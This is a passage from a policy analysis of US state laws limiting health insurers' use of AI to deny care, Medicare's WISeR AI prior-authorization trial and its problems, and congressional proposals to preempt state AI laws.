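Indiana also bars providers from using AI or any other automated tool to submit a claim unless a provider or "other person involved in the development of the claim" reviews it. It seems fair to require this review before a hospital's software raises a billing code if an insurer has to put a person in charge of lowering one.

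An insurer's reviewer must look at the medical record, while a provider's reviewer could be a billing clerk who looks only at the claim. But the provider's duty applies to every claim, and the insurer's applies only to some reductions. The act does not define "review" for either side, so a hospital clerk might approve claims in bulk and an insurer's contractor might then reduce them after a glance at the record.

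North Carolina's House Bill 565 would similarly restrict both AI denials by insurers and AI billing by providers. It would also require the state to include a sole-basis rule in its contracts with Medicaid plans. Despite interest from Republican legislators, there is no sign that the bill has become law.

### Connecticut's employee plans and the bills that failed

A state can also set rules as an employer. On 16 September 2026, Connecticut announced rules on insurers' use of AI in its state employee health plans. Comptroller Sean Scanlon wants legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated plans, according to *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026).

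This route avoids ERISA, which does not apply to the plans that governments provide for their own workers, so Connecticut can write rules for these plans even if they are self-insured. Connecticut could also argue that its terms for hiring an insurer fall under the exemption for a state's own use of AI in Trump's planned federal bill. The rules protect only people in those plans, but insurers that adapt their systems for a customer as large as a state may find it easier to accept a wider law.

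California has since added more laws on AI in health care. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, dated 8 October, said that three of the more than twenty AI-related laws signed the week before significantly affect the field. None of the three is known to change the rules for insurers' coverage decisions.

Similar bills failed in several states. Rhode Island's bill to restrict AI in coverage denials passed one chamber in 2025 over insurers' opposition, then stalled. This happened before Trump signed his executive order, so the order cannot have been the cause. The failure looks more like the defeat of Florida's insurance bill, which insurers also opposed.

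In 2026, bills also died in New Hampshire and Louisiana. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026) would have required notice of insurers' AI use and a human decision in utilization review. The Senate withdrew it on 28 May, according to National Law Review, which listed bills in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma as still pending in July. Neither appears to have passed. There are no reports of White House pressure against any of these four bills, and most bills in any legislature fail even without such pressure.

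### Why published counts differ

Published counts of states with such laws vary. Silverboard and colleagues listed six for 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* each listed seven. Diaz's *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (2026) listed 13.

Timing explains part of the difference. Silverboard and colleagues published on 26 May, before Colorado's and Illinois's bills became law. Most of the rest comes from what each list includes. RISE included Illinois's law on downcoding but put Indiana's law and Maryland's HB 1563 "beside this group", even though Indiana's law also restricts the use of AI in downcoding. Silverboard and colleagues counted both Indiana and Maryland. Diaz's list covers AI in health care more broadly, including patient consent, and names Rhode Island, where the 2025 insurance bill failed.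 Some lists also mix bills with laws. An earlier National Law Review summary covered "legislation" in six states, including the four whose bills had died or were still pending in July.

Adding the yearly lists together would also count Illinois and Maryland more than once, because each passed laws in more than one year. Six states had laws before 2026, and seven others passed them this year, for a total of 13. RISE also lists Connecticut among the states with earlier laws, which would make the total 14, but Scanlon's request suggests that Connecticut's existing law does less than his new rules. A stricter count might drop Arizona, whose law does not mention AI, or Indiana, whose human-review rule covers only downcoding.

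Summaries of the laws also contain mistakes. Silverboard and colleagues called Georgia's bill SB 544, but the legislature's text is numbered SB 444. They dated Washington's law to 26 March, three days after the governor signed it. They also wrote that Utah's rule on independent judgment applies to "healthcare professionals", but the act's wording is only "an individual". An insurer relying on the summary would do more than Utah requires, and a patient might wrongly assume that a clinician had made the first denial.

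## Medicare's own trial of AI in prior authorization

Arizona, Texas and Washington restrict how insurers may use AI to refuse care. In January 2026 the federal government began a trial of AI in prior authorization in those three states and in New Jersey, Ohio and Oklahoma. The trial covers traditional Medicare, which had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the trial one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the program's history.

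CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, announced WISeR in June 2025. Earlier that week, dozens of private insurers had pledged to require prior authorization less often, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

### What the trial covers

CMS invited technology companies to apply and chose one for each state. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) describes a six-year trial that ends on 31 December 2031. The table's list of companies comes from Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026).

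| State | Company | State law limiting insurers' AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | No |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | No |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No |
| Texas | Cohere Health | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| Washington | Virtix Health | In force since 11 June 2026 |

Most of the services are elective treatments for pain, such as steroid injections near the spine, fusion of neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees and implanted nerve stimulators. The list also includes incontinence devices and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS tried to leave out care that would be dangerous to delay. It has also postponed adding two planned services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

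KFF found that about 207,500 people with traditional Medicare in the six states had at least one of the listed services in 2024. That is roughly 3% of people with traditional Medicare in those states.

### Medicare's case on fraud and waste

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Some of these services also harm patients, since unnecessary surgery carries the same risks as necessary surgery. CMS cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasted, which is less relevant because it covers the whole health system.

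CMS can cite earlier successes with prior authorization. After it began requiring approval for a group of outpatient procedures that includes eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar requirement for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The ambulance study is better evidence because it included measures of harm. But Medicare's regular claims contractors reviewed those requests and did not share in the savings.

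Skin substitutes are the most striking example of possible abuse. Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal inspectors reported several cases of fraud. In 2024, skin substitutes accounted for 83% of spending on the services CMS chose for WISeR.

But prior authorization is a poor remedy for this, because most of the increase came from prices. The average cost per treatment rose more than ninefold, while use rose 84%. CMS cut the price nationwide on 1 January 2026 and expects the cut to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. The other WISeR services cost about $2 billion nationwide in 2024, and the six states have about a fifth of the patients, so the companies have roughly $400 million a year of other spending to review. Much of that presumably pays for care that patients need.

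### From request to appeal

A doctor in Ohio who wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain can send the request and the patient's records to Innovaccer, or to Medicare's regular claims contractor, which forwards them. Innovaccer is supposed to answer requests sent through its online portal within 72 hours. Requests sent through the contractor may take longer, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

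The company's software may approve the request without a person, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case before the company can refuse it. Bair (2026) therefore prefers the term "AI-assisted" for WISeR in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*. CMS's rule, as described in the request for applications, does not specify how closely the clinician must read the record, so a clinician could still agree with the software after ten seconds.

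After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. She can also skip prior authorization, give the injection and bill Medicare. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The doctor typically has 45 days to send any records the company asks for, and the review can take weeks or months.

CMS therefore correctly describes prior authorization under WISeR as optional, but the doctor can't avoid review altogether unless she qualifies for an exemption.

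A Medicare patient can appeal only after Medicare denies a claim, so the patient must first have the treatment and risk having to pay for it. A patient who can't afford that risk must rely on the doctor to resubmit the request. In private coverage, a patient can appeal a refusal of prior authorization before treatment.

### How the companies earn money

Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. It pays the WISeR companies a percentage of the money that their refusals save. CMS calculates this in four steps:

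1. It counts the refused requests that never led to a paid claim.
2. It multiplies them by the average Medicare payment for that service in the region over the previous 12 months, including other services billed with it.
3. It subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare would probably have denied anyway, based on past denial rates.
4. It pays the company a share of what remains, adjusted for quality.

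The request for applications does not state the company's share. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, according to the version history in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), so some details may now differ.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Two companies each receive 10,000 requests for a $1,000 treatment, and Medicare's rules exclude 1,000 of them. The careful company refuses exactly those. The strict company also refuses 500 requests that it should have approved. Doctors get half of these wrongful refusals overturned, and the other 250 patients go without treatment. Medicare used to deny 3% of such claims, and each company's share is 10%.

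| | Careful company | Strict company |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Refusals overturned | 0 | 250 |
| Refusals that stand | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Spending avoided | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| After the 3% reduction | $970,000 | $1,212,500 |
| Company's 10% share | $97,000 | $121,250 |

The strict company earns an extra $24,250 from the 250 patients who should have been treated. Neither company earns anything directly from an approval, however quick or accurate.

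Several of CMS's safeguards cover refusals that doctors contest. If a doctor resubmits a request, CMS can withhold the company's payment for up to a year, and it takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. A company generally gets only one payment for repeated refusals of the same treatment within 120 days. The company also pays for the review of resubmitted requests, according to an FAQ posted by Warren County, New Jersey. Because of these rules, the strict company earns nothing from the 250 refusals that doctors overturned.

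They do nothing about the other 250, which nobody successfully contested. Patients in those cases depend on the clinician's review and on CMS's annual quality adjustment, which draws on audits of the companies' decisions, their response times, and surveys of doctors and patients. In the example, ignoring review costs, CMS would have to cut the strict company's pay by more than 20% before it earned less than the careful one. The request for applications doesn't specify how large the cut could be. CMS can also expel a company from the trial, which is probably a stronger deterrent if CMS's audits sample refusals that nobody challenged.

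The bonuses that Nebraska bans go to individual reviewers. WISeR pays the reviewer's employer instead, which still gives the employer a financial interest in refusals.

### Delays and errors in the first year

Technical problems pushed the start from 1 to 15 January. In June, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir 2026, KFF Health News) reported that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had for years driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. In February he arrived to learn that he now needed approval. He drove home and returned about a month later for the injection. The two round trips took ten hours. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill out a form about how he felt, but he hadn't gone.

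Much of what is known about the companies' performance comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the trial and its AI tools. In September it published about 1,000 pages of contracts, internal reports and complaints from doctors (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). EFF found that one prior authorization request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

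A second batch, made public on 27 October, contains letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes these complaints from February and March:

- Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though its limit for a first decision was three days.
- Innovaccer missed the original deadline for opening its portal and then an extended one, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.
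- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, as CMS learned in late February.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. Most of these failures are administrative and could have happened without AI. The question about Virtix's denials is more serious because it concerns whether the company was following Medicare's guidance.

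Patients had to wait, whatever the cause. In April, the University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections, according to the Office of Sen. Cantwell. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals that month, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. Hospitals dislike prior authorization and had reason to report the worst cases, but CMS's own letters support the complaint about delays.

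The dispute over waiting times is partly about when the wait ends. Lawmakers objected in a June letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) that a reported turnaround of one to three days seemed to count only the time until the company decided. The doctor also needs a tracking number to bill Medicare. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Medicare refused to pay some Arizona doctors who had approval because the number often arrived days later.

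Data on approvals are less complete. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative, which cites the Washington Post, Texas doctors got initial approval for about 62% of requests early in the trial, and the share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. These figures imply that the reviewing physicians approved more than half of the requests they saw. Medicare Advantage plans often approve over 90%, but WISeR covers only services that CMS considers prone to misuse, so one would expect its approval rate to be lower.

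*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reported that EFF's records also showed 5,944 denials. It is hard to judge how strict the companies were without knowing how many requests they handled, and the total doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

CMS has since reduced the burden on some doctors. It had planned to exempt those who got at least 90% of their requests approved, but the threshold in use is 80%, and the first exemptions last a year, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). This should spare exempt doctors' patients a wait. It also removes requests that the companies could have earned money by refusing.

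### Fewer procedures, but perhaps not less waste

The best evidence on what WISeR has achieved comes from a study that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published in the medical journal JAMA on 26 October. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the first half of 2026. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives these changes in the number of procedures:

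| | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the trial | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the trial but postponed | −2% | +5% |

Levin-Scherz estimates the drop relative to other states at about 15% for the injections and 20% for the other services. The postponed services showed no significant change, which is good evidence that the trial caused the decline. The records also include patients without Medicare, whom WISeR doesn't affect, so the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger.

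The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see. Delays could also explain some of the change, because an injection postponed from March to May lowers the first quarter's count without saving Medicare anything. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful. CMS would need to know that before calling the trial a success, since a company that refused requests at random would also reduce the number of procedures.

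### Why state limits do not apply

Of the laws against AI-only denials in Washington, Texas and Arizona, only Texas's was in force in the first 90 days of 2026, although *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) says all three were. All three are now in force, but none of them binds WISeR.

The state laws regulate insurers and health plans under state jurisdiction. In traditional Medicare, the federal government pays for care itself, and the Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations unless Congress allows it. A state would have little more success regulating the technology companies, because it would be trying to control how they do the federal government's work. CMS runs the trial under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets it test new ways of paying for care and waive some of Medicare's rules. All of this would still hold if a later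 president withdrew Trump's executive order.

The same company could therefore work under two sets of rules in one city. If Cohere reviewed a spinal injection for a state-regulated insurer in Houston, Texas law would bar its software from making a denial "wholly or partly". If it reviewed the same procedure for another Houston patient with traditional Medicare, only the federal rules would apply.

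### Attempts in Congress to stop the trial

Members of both parties have opposed WISeR, though not consistently. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to deny the trial funding, but Congress left the funding ban out of the final spending law. The committee approved a similar ban in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

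Democrats also tried to use the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule. CMS had never submitted WISeR to Congress, and its parent department argued that the notice launching the trial was only guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, disagreed. Its *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded on 12 May that the notice was a rule because it made either prior authorization or review before payment mandatory for the chosen services.

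That decision allowed a faster vote on repeal but did not suspend the trial. On 16 July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, to repeal WISeR. Trump would also have had to sign the resolution, which was unlikely because his administration had created the program.

The House committee's spending bill stalled, and the temporary funding law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the trial. Democrats could try to cut off its funding in the next spending bill. That would put more pressure on Trump than a separate repeal bill, because a veto would also block funding for other programs.

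## Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws

Unlike Trump's executive order, a statute passed by Congress can override state AI laws. Congress has considered several such proposals since 2025 and passed none. They vary widely in scope. The first would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most of their rules on insurers' software, while the leading bill today would not affect those rules.

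Washington's SB 5395 is a good test of each proposal because it combines rules on who may deny care, the data AI tools use, discrimination and reporting.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215–214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill's definition of an automated decision system included software that produces a score or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, and a program that recommends denying a spinal MRI closely fits that definition.

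The clause made exceptions for criminal laws, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treat AI like other systems with a similar function. If Washington's law had existed then, its clinician rule might have survived under the last exception, since it bars denials of care by a fixed list as well as by AI. Its rules on data, discrimination and reporting probably would not have survived, because they single out AI. Of the state laws passed by then, Arizona's would have had the best chance because it never mentions AI.

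In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to new federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him that had more exceptions, including one for child safety laws, but then withdrew her support. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

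In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". That is largely true for private health insurance. General federal rules on claims and appeals would have remained, but none dealt specifically with AI.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on 19 November that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. House leaders hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up in early December. Trump signed his executive order days later.

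### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law. They have no legal force and contain nothing specific to health care or insurance claims, according to KFF. The White House wanted Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but let states keep enforcing general laws against AI developers and users, including consumer protection laws.

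Washington's law protects consumers, but parts of it apply only to AI, so it is unclear which side of that line it falls on. The White House also opposed state laws that unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. The clinician rule should pass that test, because in Washington an unlicensed clerk may not deny care on medical grounds either. The reporting rule is more vulnerable, because an insurer doesn't have to count the denials its staff made with a paper checklist and could call the AI count an extra burden.

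Another recommendation was that states should not punish AI developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. This might protect a company that sells review software, but Washington State regulates the insurer that uses it.

Blackburn released her own draft bill the same week. It ran to hundreds of pages on other subjects, but its override of state law was narrower. It would have overridden state rules on how developers of the most powerful models manage catastrophic risks, and most state laws on digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. It would have left generally applicable law in place, including the regulation of particular industries. Washington's law regulates insurance, so it would probably have stayed in force.

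### Laws on developing AI and laws on using it

In June, two members of the House tried to separate rules for companies that build AI from rules for those that use it. They were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had favored stricter oversight of AI. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

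The draft defined development as what happens before a company makes a model available for use. This includes choosing what to train the model to do, training it, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted state laws on the "use" of AI products and laws of general applicability. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that the draft left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope.

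Under the draft, an insurer that buys a general-purpose model and trains it further on its own past decisions would be both the developer and a user of the new model. A state could no longer tell the insurer how to do that training, but could still require a clinician to review any denial the model recommends.

Some state rules are harder to classify. Bullock, who works on AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law on pigs that could not walk. (The California pork rule that the court upheld in 2023 is a different law.) California had banned the sale of meat from these pigs, but federal law reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses to the federal government. The court treated the sales ban as an order to slaughterhouses,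 because otherwise any state could avoid the federal law by rewriting its slaughterhouse rules as sales bans. Bullock concluded that the draft would probably override a state law if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop AI.

Most of Washington's law passes this test easily. An insurer can have a clinician make the denials, and can count those that AI aided, without changing the model. The discrimination rule is less clear. If a model underestimates Black patients' needs because it was trained on their past health care costs, the most direct remedy is to change how it is developed by training it differently. But the insurer could also correct the model's scores before acting on them, or stop using it for that decision, so Washington would have a good argument that its rule concerns use.

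The draft would have been more likely to override other states' laws. California and Maryland require insurers to revise their tools when reviews find problems, and revising a model may mean retraining it. An insurer could also argue that Alabama's ban on relying on group datasets regulates how the model is built. Alabama could reply that it regulates only what insurers use, and the draft's explicit exemption for laws on use would support that argument. Bullock found the exemption "somewhat opaque" and thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's general AI law and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

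Trahan's office had a much shorter list, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It named California laws on disclosing training data and marking AI-generated content, along with California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most powerful models. None of these laws concerns insurance. The list shows what Trahan intended, but a court interpreting the measure would start with its text.

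Even so, the draft drew immediate criticism. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the ban, then introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees that day.

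The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and reporting of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that states could still regulate companies that deploy or use AI. The bill's own duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

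This would not affect Washington's law. Although the bill restricts state rules on outside audits, it would not affect Nebraska's power to hire an outside firm to audit an insurer's software, because those audits have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of whether the exemptions would hold if courts read the word "developer" broadly. That question matters less for insurers than it did under the June draft, because a court could call an insurer a developer and still find no state insurance rule for the bill to override.

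The changes won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the broader ban and now supports the bill, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on a separate bill being negotiated by Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the federal government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text. Washington State's law would remain in force if the override covered only the bill's own subject, but not if it were written like the 2025 moratorium.

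On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act. It calls for "floor preemption", meaning federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. Federal law would override weaker state laws and also apply in states that have none. The bill covers only catastrophic risk, so this would not affect insurance laws unless a later version covered more subjects. Courts might then have to decide which state laws protect people better than the federal rule. That could be difficult in health insurance, because an extra review might catch mistakes but also delay care.

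| Proposal | State laws it would override | Effect on Washington's law |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI or automated decisions, for ten years | Would block most of the AI rules; the clinician rule might survive |
| Republican language, November 2025 | State AI laws, but it never reached a vote | Unknown |
| White House framework, March 2026 | "Cumbersome" AI laws | Unclear |
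| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Rules on catastrophic risk and digital replicas | Probably none |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Probably none |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk | None |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, but no published text | Unknown |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the bill on the same subject | None |

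These answers leave out a law from 1945 that might have protected Washington's rules even from the moratorium.

### The McCarran–Ferguson Act

In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that selling insurance across state lines is interstate commerce. The ruling made insurance subject to federal law and cast doubt on the states' power to regulate it. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran–Ferguson Act, which protects state laws that regulate "the business of insurance" unless a federal statute "specifically relates" to that business.

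The moratorium did not mention insurance, so a state could have argued that the moratorium was a general technology law and did not displace state insurance rules. To win that argument, Washington State would have had to show that SB 5395 regulates the business of insurance, and it isn't obvious that utilization review is part of that business.

The best precedent for the other side is *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), in which an insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments and charges were reasonable. The Supreme Court reasoned that this peer review did not spread risk among policyholders, was separate from the contract between insurer and patient, and involved people outside the insurance industry. An insurer that hires a company like Cohere to review requests is doing something similar.

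But courts read antitrust exemptions like the one in *Pireno* narrowly. In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Supreme Court said that the part of the Act protecting state laws is broader and covers laws meant to ensure that insurers carry out their contracts with policyholders. A health policy typically promises to pay for medically necessary care, so a rule about who decides what is necessary affects whether the insurer keeps that promise.

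Washington's clinician rule should therefore qualify. Its rules on AI tools and reporting probably qualify too, because they help the state check how insurers make these decisions.

Laws on downcoding are less secure, because downcoding disputes often involve only the insurer and the doctor. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that an insurer's price agreements with pharmacies were not part of the "business of insurance". That was another antitrust case, so Indiana and Illinois could still rely on *Fabe*, but their argument would be weaker than Washington's.

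Despite the McCarran–Ferguson Act, Congress can override state insurance law whenever it makes clear that it is legislating about insurance. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a federal law allowing banks in small towns to sell insurance overrode a Florida ban on such sales. A new AI bill could do the same by naming health insurers. A bill that applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law" might also succeed, although states would have grounds to challenge it.

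The Act would probably do little to protect state insurance laws from conditions on federal money. If a state agreed not to enforce its insurance law in return for a broadband grant, the federal government could argue that the state had chosen to do so and that no statute had overridden its law. Cruz's version of the moratorium was therefore more dangerous to insurance laws than it might seem, given that it was tied to a single grant program.

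### The argument for one national standard

AHIP wants one national approach to AI, and the Alliance of Community Health Plans has complained about the patchwork of state and federal rules. AHIP spokesperson Chris Bond told KFF Health News that AI can improve patients' experience, close gaps in care and cut administrative costs.

The state laws have fairly similar central requirements, so the best evidence for a costly patchwork comes from their reporting rules. Maryland requires a quarterly count that covers any software, while Washington requires a yearly percentage that covers only software that learns from data. An insurer in both states has to keep two sets of figures that can't be compared. One federal definition would cost insurers less and give the public better statistics.

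A national rule could also cover self-insured plans, which state laws mostly can't reach. This may be the strongest argument for federal action, at least for patients. KFF adds that one standard could be easier for the public to understand, but warns that the current administration's preference for deregulation could mean lax oversight. It cites a proposed regulation that would drop some federal certification standards for health software, including some that require transparency about AI's data sources.

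None of the proposals described above would create the standard the insurers argue for. The FRONTIER Act would put new duties on AI developers and leave states to regulate insurers. The moratorium would have removed state rules without creating federal ones. New York legislator Alex Bores raised this objection in February, and it still applies.

Doctors doubt that AI will cut paperwork as much as insurers promise. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that insurers already use AI, but doctors still face delays, unexplained decisions and "crushing administrative work". The association's members earn more when insurers deny less, but delays in prior authorization are well documented, including in Medicare's own trial.

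**State insurance regulators** opposed the 2025 moratorium. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) warned Congress that the moratorium's definitions were so broad that they would cover ordinary software insurers use for calculations and forecasts. If the NAIC was right, the moratorium could have weakened oversight of many insurer practices besides AI denials, including pricing. The regulators had an interest in protecting their own authority, but they also already examine insurers' finances and conduct, and no federal agency has comparable experience with private health insurers.

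State legislators suspect that insurers object more to regulation itself than to differences between states' rules. Linda Ujifusa, the Democratic senator behind Rhode Island's failed bill, described "tremendous opposition" to anything that regulates tactics such as prior authorization. In a letter criticizing her bill, AHIP called for "balanced policies that promote innovation while protecting patients."

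The suspicion seems partly fair, because states can make their laws more alike without Congress. The NAIC writes model laws for that purpose, and states such as Washington and Utah have borrowed wording from earlier laws. Insurers that mainly wanted uniform rules could ask every state to pass the same text. But this would be slow, since a state can refuse or change the wording, and it would not cover self-insured plans.

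### After the November elections

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January, when Democrats take over both chambers, will expire, so Trahan and Obernolte would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. The bill has supporters in both parties. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement published by Obernolte's office that it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

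The elections make a ban like the 2025 moratorium much less likely. According to Broadband Breakfast, the question passes to a Democratic House just as Trahan is rewriting the leading bill to protect stronger state laws. But Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono thinks this could lead to a modest compromise.

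Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The most likely subject is the catastrophic risk of the most powerful models, which members of both parties have already written bills to address. Such a law would probably leave Washington State's rules on insurers in force. It would also leave workers in self-insured plans without similar protection, unless Congress added a separate rule for health coverage.

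Republicans control Congress for another month, and they could try to attach a ban on state AI laws to the spending bill due by 11 December, as they tried to do with the defense bill a year ago. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to help pass a ban weeks before they take over.

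## What the state laws have in common, whom they cover and whether human review works

By the count used so far, 13 states limit how health insurers use AI to refuse care. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota, whose law took effect on 25 August. The law bars insurers from refusing care through AI alone and requires them to tell members and the state when they use AI in utilization review.

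Almost all 14 laws are based on the idea that software may approve care but a person must take responsibility for refusing it. This helps only patients covered by state law, and only if the people reviewing the software's advice sometimes reject it.

### Deciding, disclosing, inspecting and punishing

| | Usual rule | Stricter states |
|---|---|---|
| Who must decide | A clinician makes or reviews a denial on medical grounds | California and Washington: the clinician must also consider the patient's history and the doctor's recommendation |
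| What insurers disclose | A general notice or written policy on their use of AI | Maryland and Washington: figures on denials that involved AI, sent to the regulator |
| Who may inspect | The state insurance regulator, often with no special powers over software | Nebraska and Texas: the regulator may inspect the software's use at any time |
| What a violation costs | Whatever the regulator could already impose | California: a fine for each failure, and criminal liability for a willful violation by a health plan |

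The laws are most alike on who must decide, but there are exceptions. Texas regulates the software's role instead of the reviewer's, Indiana requires human review only for downcoding, and Utah's law may let someone without a license make the first denial.

Disclosures seldom include anything about the patient's own case. Washington does better than most states. A denial there must give the patient and her doctor the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the clinician who oversaw it, according to National Law Review. That is more useful than a notice that the insurer uses AI, since most insurers do. For example, an orthopedic surgeon who learns that a dermatologist refused a spinal scan can cite the reviewer's specialty in the appeal.

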